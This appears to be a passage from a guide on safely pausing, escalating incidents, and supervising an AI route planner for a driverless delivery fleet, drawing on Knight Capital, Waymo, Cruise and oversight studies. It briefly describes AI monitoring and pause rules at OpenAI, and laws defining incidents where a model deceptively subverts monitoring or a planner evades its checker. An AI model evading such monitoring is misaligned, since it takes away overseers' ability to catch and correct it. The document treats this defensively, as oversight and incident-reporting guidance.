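Staggering alone doesn't reduce the dispatchers' work, but it lets vehicles keep driving or finish deliveries until their turn comes, instead of standing in traffic. The company can stagger the stops only while the remaining vehicles can drive safely. If it has found a brake fault, it can't leave 185 vehicles on the road while it deals with the first 15.

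A local safe stop is the better investment because it reduces the dispatchers' work. But the one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and the event that causes the pause may make it wrong. In a blackout or a snowstorm, half the vehicles might fail to find a place to park, leaving the dispatchers with 100 requests that would take 1 hour 40 minutes to handle. If the company also pauses the vehicles in groups, it has a chance to notice this and can delay the next group if 25 of the first 50 vehicles request help.

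Dispatchers should answer the most dangerous requests first. A vehicle on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station comes before one that is double-parked, and a vehicle that blocks others comes before the vehicles behind it. Requests that follow a collision also need priority, because the vehicle will not move until a person has checked the situation.

Authorities may also set deadlines. Rules that took effect in Shanghai on 30 October 2026 require a company to send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. In that time, the delivery company's dispatchers could handle 15 of 200 requests, and they might not know which of the other 185 vehicles needed a crew.

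The company could also act early and stop sending vehicles out of the depot once ten requests are waiting, which means a delay of about ten minutes. This does little harm if the queue clears, and it keeps more vehicles from joining the jam if it doesn't.

### Rehearse the stop

A written plan is not enough without practice. Cruise had a playbook for responding to a crash, but on the night of 2 October its staff did not follow it because it was "too manually intensive", according to the investigators' report. Koopman found no mention in the reports of training for such a crisis, and no sign that anyone working for Cruise had called the emergency services, although a bystander did. Koopman recommends regular practice, and a script for what the remote staff must tell the people who manage the response. The delivery company's script should begin with an instruction to call an ambulance if anyone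 might be hurt.

The company can start with an exercise on paper, in which the shift supervisor, dispatchers and engineers talk through a pause minute by minute. This is an easy way to find missing phone numbers and unclear responsibilities. Next, it can pause the planner for ten vehicles on a quiet night, and later for the whole fleet. Running the fixed routes for half an hour reduces the day's deliveries by less than 1%, though the changeover will add some delay.

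Each drill should produce figures that the company can compare with its assumptions:

- the time until every vehicle is in a safe state
- the share of vehicles that asked for help
- the number that stopped in a traffic lane
- the volume that the fixed routes carried
- any bookings, charges or sub-tasks that the planner or an agent left behind

A drill in good conditions will make the plan look better than it is, so the company should also practise with the network switched off, the closure feed down, or two dispatchers absent. It can simulate the most dangerous combinations and try the rest on a closed site.

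Outsiders need to take part too, because firefighters and police officers are often the first to reach a stopped vehicle. California law now lets emergency officials move a driverless car or have it moved, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo reports that it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. Smith wants companies to plan with local officials for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and too few recovery crews. The plans should also cover other companies' fleets, since a blackout will stop them all on the same streets and the companies may call the same tow trucks.

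A failed drill should change how the company operates. Suppose its safety case relies on the whole fleet reaching a safe state within 35 minutes, but a drill with the network down takes two hours. The company should then run only as many vehicles as it can stop within 35 minutes until it has improved their ability to park.

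## Escalate and report an incident

A company that has rehearsed a pause well can still order it too late to prevent harm. An *escalation procedure* sets out in advance who judges whether an alert is serious, who has the authority to act on it, and how quickly they must be reached and make a decision. Afterwards, the company may also have to report the incident to an authority within days.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

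The trading firm Knight Capital had no such procedure when a faulty software release cost it over $460 million on 1 August 2012. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had updated its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Nobody checked the work. When orders for the new service arrived, the eighth server ran the old code, which no longer counted the shares it had traded and so kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

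At about 8:01, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of employees about an error in the router, and it had sent 97 messages by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts. Employees generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

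The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading on the live market. To try to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started running the old code too, and the router sent even more unwanted orders. A rollback makes matters worse when the fault is in the earlier version.

The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of trading, but in the first few minutes the staff knew only that one account held positions they couldn't explain. Disconnecting the router would also have delayed genuine orders, so the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Staff in that situation need a rule that requires them to stop even if they don't yet understand the cause.

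### Grade an incident by the harm it could cause

The delivery company rates each incident by the harm that occurred and by the harm that could plausibly have followed, and uses the higher rating. A scale based only on actual harm would have put the Knight emails at the bottom, because at 8:01 the fault had not yet cost Knight anything. If a vehicle drives past a barrier and stops a metre from a crew in a trench, the company treats the incident as having nearly killed someone, even if the only damage is a scratched barrier.

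The times below are illustrative. They run from the alert, even if nobody reads it straight away.

| Level | Trigger | Who gets the page | Decision due | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Irregularity | No sign of danger, such as 34 rejections in a day | Duty engineer | Noon the next day | The incident moves to level 2 |
| 2. Warning | A vehicle enters a closed road with nobody nearby, or 8 vehicles do so in 30 days | Safety manager | 24 hours | The planner loses the affected districts, or half its volume if the fault is everywhere |
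| 3. Danger | 30 rejections in an hour, or a vehicle passes a barrier where a crew is at work | Shift supervisor; planner engineer after 5 minutes without a reply | 15 minutes | The planner drops to half its volume |
| 4. Harm | An injury that the planner may have contributed to, or two closed-road entries within an hour | Shift supervisor and safety manager; chief executive after 5 minutes without a reply | 10 minutes | The planner pauses |

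Two closed-road entries within an hour are a good reason to wake the chief executive. At the normal rate of 3 in 30 days, two would fall that close together by chance only about once in seven years.

A page must require a reply. It goes to a person on duty instead of a shared mailbox, and it includes what happened, the level, the deadline and what the system will do if nobody replies. Sending a page doesn't delay any automatic response, such as the gateway's hold on new plans when the checker fails.

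Early information is often wrong, so anyone on duty may raise the level of an incident. Only the safety manager may lower it, and must write down the reason. Without this rule, a tired supervisor could turn a 15-minute deadline into a 24-hour one by describing the incident more mildly.

Some of the most urgent alerts come from outside the company. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Since July 2026, California has required driverless-car companies to have a dedicated line for emergency officials, answered within 30 seconds by staff who can see the vehicle's situation. The delivery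 company should let the person who answers that line open a level 3 or 4 incident without asking anyone.

### Decide what silence means

The last column of the table is the hardest to agree on, because the company must commit in advance to a loss that nobody will have approved on the day. OpenAI adopted a strict default of this kind after a security incident in the summer of 2026 and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

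OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to slower, more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

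In most companies, an engineer who wants to stop a profitable system has to show that it is faulty, and until then the system keeps running. OpenAI's rule instead requires a pause when staff are uncertain. If Knight had applied this rule to the first email, the router would have been off by 8:31, an hour before the market opened. The router would have traded for 30 of the 45 minutes if Knight had applied the rule only at the opening. The deadline therefore has to suit the speed of the harm as well as the time staff need to investigate.

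OpenAI's deadline starts at the alert, which the company aims to issue within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity, so an hour may pass before a pause. The delivery planner makes 417 plans in that time. People have to carry out the pause, and OpenAI mentions no automatic cut-off if all three teams fail to act. The delivery company can add one by using the permit that its gateway needs to accept plans. When a level 4 deadline passes without a decision, the monitor stops renewing the permit.

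Applying the rule to ordinary alerts would cause many needless pauses. In a quiet month, only 18 in 100 of the delivery company's alerts point to a real fault. If staff could disprove half of the 82 false alerts within 30 minutes, the company would still pause the planner 59 times, 41 of them for false alerts. A training run can usually wait without endangering anyone, but each pause of the planner cuts deliveries by 40%. The table therefore reserves automatic pauses for level 4.

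OpenAI estimates that close monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the share varies considerably between workloads. An operator that spends $100,000 a month running a language-model planner might therefore budget another $20,000 a month for this level of monitoring. OpenAI hasn't said how many alerts or pauses have occurred under its new rule, so outsiders can't yet judge whether teams follow it when a pause would delay an important project.

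### Save the evidence before changing anything

Engineers under pressure want to restart the planner, but a restart can erase the records that would explain the incident. If anyone may be in danger, the company should stop the planner, then copy the records, and only then attempt a repair. The gateway makes this order practical because it can block plans without changing the planner's memory or logs.

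Sidhu and colleagues divide the records an investigator needs into technical and organisational ones. For the delivery planner, the technical records are the release, map and list of closures in use at the time, the proposed route, the checker's decision and the vehicle's own data. The list of closures needs special care because the feed keeps updating it, and an hour later nobody can tell from the current list which closures the planner had when it sent the vehicle.

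The organisational records cover recent changes to the design, the safeguards in place, and who approved what. The company should add every page and reply, with their times. From the technical records alone, it might learn that the map was out of date but not that a manager had postponed the update to save money.

The delivery company should copy a vehicle's data as soon as an incident reaches level 2, because the vehicle may not keep the data for long and newer events can replace it. Two industry associations warn that, on heavy vehicles, sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for storing detailed recordings over several months (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The UN driving rules require a storage system for safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, but that system records how the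 vehicle drove, and the planner's choices are stored elsewhere.

It is harder to reconstruct what agents built on language models did. Sidhu and colleagues warn that these agents' memory systems may not support an investigation, especially when several agents work together. The operator should therefore log each instruction, tool call and permission change outside the agent. Such logs often contain customers' personal data, so the company has to limit who may read them and set a date for deleting them, with an exception for open incidents.

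### Who must report, and how fast

The following rules set fixed deadlines.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal crash order | Listed manufacturers and operators, to the road safety regulator | A crash with a death, a trip to hospital for treatment, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, an opened air bag or a towed vehicle | 5 days |
| US federal crash order | The same | Most other crashes with property damage | 15th of the next month |
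| California notice of noncompliance | Manufacturer, to the Department of Motor Vehicles | A police notice of an alleged traffic violation | 72 hours, or 24 if urgent |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider of a high-risk AI system, to a national authority or the EU's AI Office | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | A death | 10 days |
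| | | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier AI model, to the Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | The same developer, to an appropriate authority | One with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

**United States.** The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the federal deadlines in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which runs until April 2028. The order covers crashes in which the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The five days begin when the company receives "notice", which can be a news story or an unverified customer complaint. They are calendar days, with no extension for weekends. If a complaint reaches the delivery company's call centre on a Tuesday, the report is due on Sunday, so call centre staff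 have to know whom to tell. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

Until June 2025, companies had only one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that this forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. That is a good reason to relax the deadline. NHTSA also says that most companies contact it immediately about particularly noteworthy crashes anyway, but this is a weaker reason, because the dispute over what Cruise told regulators shows the risk of relying on voluntary disclosure.

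California uses these notices because a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has no driver to ticket. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the manufacturer must pass it on to the department. The 24-hour deadline applies if the officer asks for priority review because the driving presented a clear and potential danger of injury. The California State Assembly points out that the police don't have to send the department a copy, so the department may depend on the company to report itself, and that the rules specify no penalties for the traffic violation. California also requires crash reports in the federal format, and will keep requiring them even if the federal government stops doing so.

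The UN rules require manufacturers to provide a safety case and report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, and the guidance that defines the thresholds for critical occurrences is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs expects a vote on it in March. Neither source gives a reporting deadline in days, so manufacturers have to find it in the regulation's text. In the European Union, manufacturers already have to report data from vehicles in use under type-approval rules, which EUR-Lex publishes.

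**European Union.** Article 73 of the AI Act applies to systems it classes as high-risk, and in 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products already covered by other EU safety laws. A stand-alone system on the market before the start date falls under the obligations only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Planners in factory machines will mostly follow the rules for machinery instead.

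It is unclear whether the delivery planner counts as a safety component under the amended act. The act excludes systems that serve only purposes such as efficiency or convenience, and shortening delivery routes seems to be such a purpose. But a system still counts if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, and this planner can send a vehicle towards a road crew. The company should get legal advice well before 2028 rather than assume the planner is exempt.

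**Frontier developers.** California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful AI models. Under California's law, a "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model using deception to subvert its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York adopted the same definition. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

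These two laws do not cover most planners, because a company that only builds on somebody else's model is not the model's developer. If the delivery company's planner ran on a supplier's frontier model and began to evade its checker, the delivery company would have no duty under either law. It should still tell the supplier, which might have such a duty and might not otherwise learn of the problem.

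### Near misses and other gaps

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't, such as a vehicle entering a closed road and touching nothing. The federal order doesn't require a report of that event, but if the vehicle damages a barrier, the company must include the crash in its monthly reports. The EU's definition of a serious incident likewise covers only harm that has occurred. California's rules go a little further, since its police notices don't depend on an injury and SB 53's clause on deceptive models can apply before anyone is harmed.

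Near misses, like other leading metrics, are useful because they happen more often than the harm itself. If 1 in 50 closed-road entries injured someone, the company would see an injury only about every 17 months. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but no widely adopted system does so for AI.

The usual objection, that authorities would receive more reports than they could read, is fair if companies report everything. The delivery company's checker rejects about 7,300 plans a year, and a regulator would learn little from a form for each one. But it could easily read about 36 reports a year of closed-road entries, along with a monthly total of rejections.

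Sidhu and colleagues also found that the existing frameworks differ on basic matters. There is no standard way to assign severity, so one company's level 3 may be another's level 1. There is also no agreement on when an incident begins and ends, or whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. If one map error sends five vehicles into the same street, the delivery company could report one incident or five. It should record a single cause with five entries, so that a reader can count either. The European Commission's draft reporting template includes an "end date" but doesn't define it as the day the harm stopped or the day someone fixed the system.

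Evidence about an incident is often spread across several companies. The delivery company knows where the vehicle went, the map's publisher knows when it corrected the street, and the language model's supplier knows when it changed the model. None of them can explain the incident alone, and there is no general rule about who has to collect the evidence. A contract can at least require each supplier to keep its records and hand them over within a set time.

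Sidhu and colleagues propose an incident-report format that any company can adopt now. In the first report, the reporter includes only what they can reasonably supply and marks each item as known, estimated or unknown. Later reports carry the same reference number and add the cause. For example, a dispatcher could write within minutes that a vehicle entered Mill Street at 14:07 (known), that the city had closed it at about 13:50 (estimated), and that the cause was unknown. This makes a short deadline easier to meet, and nobody has to guess at a cause to complete the form.

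After each incident, the delivery company should ask where else the same kind of failure could happen, so that the report helps prevent the next one. For example, if the closure feed stopped without anyone noticing, the company should next examine the map and charging-point feeds. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight ran a weekend recovery test and then mistakenly used the test data for live price quotes on Monday morning, losing nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight restricted that one system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

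## Give human supervisors the time and authority to act

An escalation procedure sends each alert to a named person with a deadline. The procedure fails if that person can't recognise the fault in time, lacks the authority to stop the planner, or expects to get in trouble for stopping it. Recognising the fault may be the hardest part, because recent experiments show that people are poor at noticing when a usually reliable AI system goes wrong.

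### Three forms of supervision

People at the delivery company can approve plans one at a time, watch over many vehicles at once, or review trends.

| Form of supervision | Attention | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each plan | Full concentration, again and again | The exact plan, the limits it must respect and the steps that led to it | About five minutes per plan |
| Supervising many vehicles or planners | Long quiet periods, then several problems at once | Which vehicle or planner is in trouble, and how urgent it is | Seconds to notice a problem, minutes to solve it |
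| Reviewing trends | A few hours of analysis at a time | Counts by district, hour and version, compared with the operating band | Half a day per review |

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks at many outputs and may lead to retraining or redesign. Some supervision also happens before the system starts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they set limits for their agents and planned with them in advance, then watched them run and checked the results.

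### What approvers miss

An approver usually sees only the next step, which may look harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver would need to see the file's history to notice the problem.

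They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 960 such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
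| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain, because the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance.

Even if the delivery company's dispatchers could judge plans as quickly and as well as the best group, reviewing 417 plans an hour would occupy almost four of the five dispatchers full-time. Each day they would stop about 1,400 good plans and about 15 of the 20 bad plans, which the checker already catches.

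Real dispatchers would probably reject fewer good plans but also miss more bad ones, since only about 1 plan in 500 is bad. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this problem *approval fatigue*, in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. These users seem to move from approving steps to supervising the whole task.

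A clearer display can also give people false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In the last, twelve people checked the work of an agent that browses the web. A new display helped them find errors faster but did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error with the new display, they were more confident that the agent was right. The delivery company should therefore test a new display by counting the errors dispatchers catch, because the dispatchers' own opinion of it may be misleading.

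### Complacency and lost vigilance

*Automation complacency* is the tendency to monitor a reliable machine less carefully. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict error rates in a hospital, but they show that experience gives only partial protection against automation bias.

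*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice an AI system getting worse. Its 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of a system described as 96% accurate. The system was right in 90% of the first ten cases, then in 60%, 50% and finally none. The participants' accuracy with its help fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them also judged each sound before seeing the system's answer, and these first judgements did not become significantly less accurate, so the system's wrong answers probably caused the decline.

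Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. Even when the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 reported a decline.

A chart of the system's correct answers would have shown the collapse immediately, but the participants saw one case at a time and did not learn which answers were right. Dispatchers are in much the same position, so the delivery company must have someone review the trends instead of relying on dispatchers to report that the planner is getting worse.

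The heart-sound experiment also casts doubt on a popular remedy, recommended by Mitchell and colleagues, of having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Judging first did not improve accuracy overall, and in the final ten cases the group that did so was less accurate, at 52% compared with 65%. That result is hard to interpret because those cases also paired each sound with the wrong picture. The company should test the remedy on its own dispatchers before relying on it.

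Long waits slow people down too. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had twelve volunteers supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The volunteers judged its actions at intervals of 8 to 92 seconds, and responded more slowly after longer waits. The study was small, but a dispatcher on a quiet night may wait far longer than 92 seconds.

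Mitchell and colleagues propose that supervisors take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly practice without the AI system. They argue in their position paper that supervisors otherwise lose the skills they need when the system fails. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation. The delivery company could have its dispatchers plan one district by hand for a morning each month.

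The company could also plant one faulty plan per shift among those that dispatchers review, as long as the gateway blocks the plan whatever they decide. If a dispatcher misses several, the company should look at their workload and training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the results to judge performance. The company should agree on the limits with its staff beforehand.

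### How many requests a dispatcher can handle

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with this problem for decades, because a control room can produce more alarms than its operators can answer. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the figures that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association published in 1999:

| Alarms per operator | Assessment |
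|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in ten minutes | The goal |
| 2 in ten minutes | Manageable |
| 5 in ten minutes | Probably too many |
| More than 20 in the first ten minutes after a serious upset | Hard to cope with |

Emerson, which sells control systems, reports that this association's guidance and two later standards set the maximum manageable long-term average at 12 alarms an hour. It adds that the targets come largely from the practical experience of the companies that helped write them, so they are sensible starting points rather than measured limits of human attention.

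When the delivery company's five dispatchers reach their limit of 60 requests an hour, each handles one every five minutes. This rate equals the maximum of 12 an hour and is twice the upper limit of the goal in the 1999 guidance. It leaves a dispatcher no time for a break, a written note or a call to the shift supervisor.

Delays start well before that point because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and take five minutes on average, with some much shorter and some much longer, a standard queueing formula gives these waits:

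| Requests an hour | Per dispatcher | Requests that have to wait | Average wait across all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 13% | 16 seconds |
| 45 | 9 | 46% | Just under 2 minutes |
| 54 | 10.8 | 76% | About 8 minutes |
| 60 | 12 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

The safety case's indicator for claim 6, more than 60 requests in an hour, therefore triggers too late. A review threshold of 45 requests an hour would give a warning while most callers still get a quick answer, and staffing for an average of 30 would meet or nearly meet the guidance's goal.

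*Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators who guide automated vehicles through road works, found that people can handle several requests in parallel, within limits. However, its participants were alert and rested, and a dispatcher seven hours into a night shift may do worse.

Dispatchers' workload in the worst hours matters more than their average workload. The Institution of Chemical Engineers gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an *alarm flood*, which ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. If all 200 vehicles need help at once, each dispatcher receives 40 requests. After a similar spike in requests delayed Waymo's responses in the San Francisco blackout, the robotics researcher Missy Cummings called for rules requiring backup remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness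 During Crises*.

Operators who receive too many alarms learn to ignore them. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions in September 1998 killed two people and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Operators there had routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 in one incident. At 12 requests an hour, one dispatcher's desk would receive 288 a day. The delivery company should remove any alert that requires no action and never send routine notices through the channel for vehicles' help requests.

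### Who may do what

The company divides authority over the planner among four roles.

| Role | At the delivery company | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the planner | Head of the planner team | Changes and repairs the planner, and answers for its performance |
| Operator on shift | Shift supervisor, with the dispatchers | Restricts or pauses the planner |
| Safety reviewer | Safety engineer outside the planner team | Examines alerts, repairs and decisions not to pause |
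| Person who may order a return to service | Safety manager | Ends a pause or lifts a restriction |

The company must name one person for each role on each shift. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring system, they found two official overseers, each of whom might have left a problem to the other. A company with many software agents also needs a list of who owns each one. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, propose such a registry for hospitals. They estimate its benefits using a simulation with assumed inputs, which is not evidence that it prevents incidents. Still, a list of owners takes little effort to make.

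The safety reviewer and the safety manager should not be responsible for meeting delivery targets. Suppose the safety manager earned a bonus if the company delivered at least 95% of its normal volume in a 30-day month. The company could then lose up to 1.5 days' worth of deliveries before the manager lost the bonus. Each day of a pause loses 40% of a day's deliveries, so the company would reach that limit after 3.75 days. On the fourth day, the safety manager would have a personal reason to believe that the fault was fixed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating these roles because an overseer who benefits from an approval has an incentive not to intervene.

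Someone who loses nothing from a pause may have the opposite bias and prolong it needlessly. The company can limit this by writing down the conditions for returning the planner to service before any pause begins, and by letting the planner's owner appeal to the chief executive if the safety manager refuses to apply them.

### Protect the person who stops the planner

The pressure that tempts a manager to set a loose threshold in a busy week also falls on the shift supervisor who has to act on that threshold. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can add to this pressure by rewarding people for accepting a system's outputs quickly instead of questioning them.

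The supervisor therefore needs a working control for pausing the planner and the authority to use it without asking anyone. At the delivery company, this means either the supervisor or the safety manager can stop the gateway's permit from being renewed. A dispatcher who sees an immediate danger and can't reach the supervisor should be able to do the same.

The company should also promise not to punish anyone for a false alarm. By its own cost estimates, a pause is the cheapest response once the chance of a fault exceeds about 40%. If supervisors pause at that point, about six in ten pauses will be unnecessary, even though each was the right decision at the time. A manager who judges supervisors by whether the fault was real will teach them to wait too long. Frequent false alarms are a reason to improve the metric or retrain the whole shift.

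Decisions not to pause also need a record. After each serious alert, the supervisor can write three lines stating what the alert was, why the planner may continue, and when someone will look again. The record shows who decided not to pause, and the safety reviewer can later compare that decision with what happened. Suppose supervisors let the planner run after 20 alerts in quiet months, when 18% of alerts indicate a real fault. If they dismissed alerts at random, they would have missed about four faults. Ten missed faults would suggest that the 18% estimate is too low or that supervisors dismiss the wrong alerts.

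The times in the record are also useful. If supervisors used to spend ten minutes on each alert and now spend one, while dismissing just as many, they may have stopped examining the alerts.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal requirement for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 14 deals mainly with design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, which a button that left 200 vehicles standing in traffic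 would be unlikely to do.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use such systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must tell the provider immediately.

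A company that develops a high-risk planner and puts it into service under its own name has both sets of duties. Because of the duty to suspend use, a record showing that a supervisor saw a danger and decided not to pause could later count against the company, so managers may be tempted to keep the record vague. But without a record, the company would struggle to show that it had considered the risk.

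### Oversight in name only

Critics argue that such rules can put someone in charge who has no real chance to prevent harm, and then make that person take the blame. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how overseers experience this. In their experiment, 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. They had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. An AI system left some participants all six actions and restricted others to four, two or one.

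People with a single option chose correctly more often, but they felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups did. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants in all groups rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that it should not count as oversight under the AI Act. A delivery dispatcher has a pseudo-choice if the screen offers only "approve route" and "reject route", and rejecting the route leaves the vehicle stuck in traffic. Adding "park at the nearest legal place" would give the dispatcher a real choice.

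*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticizes Article 14 for making the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises at the deployer's workplace. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but can't stop a deployer from giving each dispatcher 20 requests an hour. It is also difficult to prove that bias affected a decision when nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to draw on current research and hold both providers and deployers accountable. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective.

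Defenders of the rules can reply that nominal oversight already breaks them. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and Article 26 requires supervisors to have authority and support. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), EU data protection regulators similarly require anyone who reviews an automated decision about a person to have the authority to overrule it and the knowledge to weigh the data. Imperfect supervisors can also be better than none. In the heart-sound experiment, participants were right in 58% of the cases in which the AI system was always wrong.

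The reply is a sound reading of the law, but it does not give anyone more time. Before the delivery company counts a person as a safeguard in its safety case, it should apply the same time limit to that person as to a monitor. No dispatcher can help in the 2.6 seconds that a vehicle has to start braking for the barrier on Mill Street. If the vehicle crashes, the company should answer for the sensors, the brakes and the route, and should not list the dispatcher as a cause. When rejections reach 34 in a day, the duty engineer has the logs, the authority to demand a restriction, and until noon the next day to act, so the company can fairly ask how the engineer used them.

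## Decide when the planner may return to service

The safety manager may end a pause, but the company makes 40% fewer deliveries on each day of waiting, and the engineers who know most about the repair badly want it to work. The company therefore needs conditions for return that someone else can check.

Suppose the city begins to close parts of streets and describes these partial closures in a new field of its feed. The planner and the checker both read this feed, but both ignore the new field. Closed-road entries increase tenfold, to about one a day. A rollback wouldn't help, because release 4.1 ignores the field too. After the eighth entry, the safety manager pauses the planner, and engineers write release 4.3, which reads the new field.

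### Five conditions for return

The planner may return when all of these hold:

1. Engineers have found the cause.
2. The repaired planner passes the eight cases that triggered the pause, and variants of them.
3. The safety case and the operating bands describe the repaired planner.
4. Someone who did not make the repair approves the return.
5. The planner comes back in stages, with tighter thresholds than usual.

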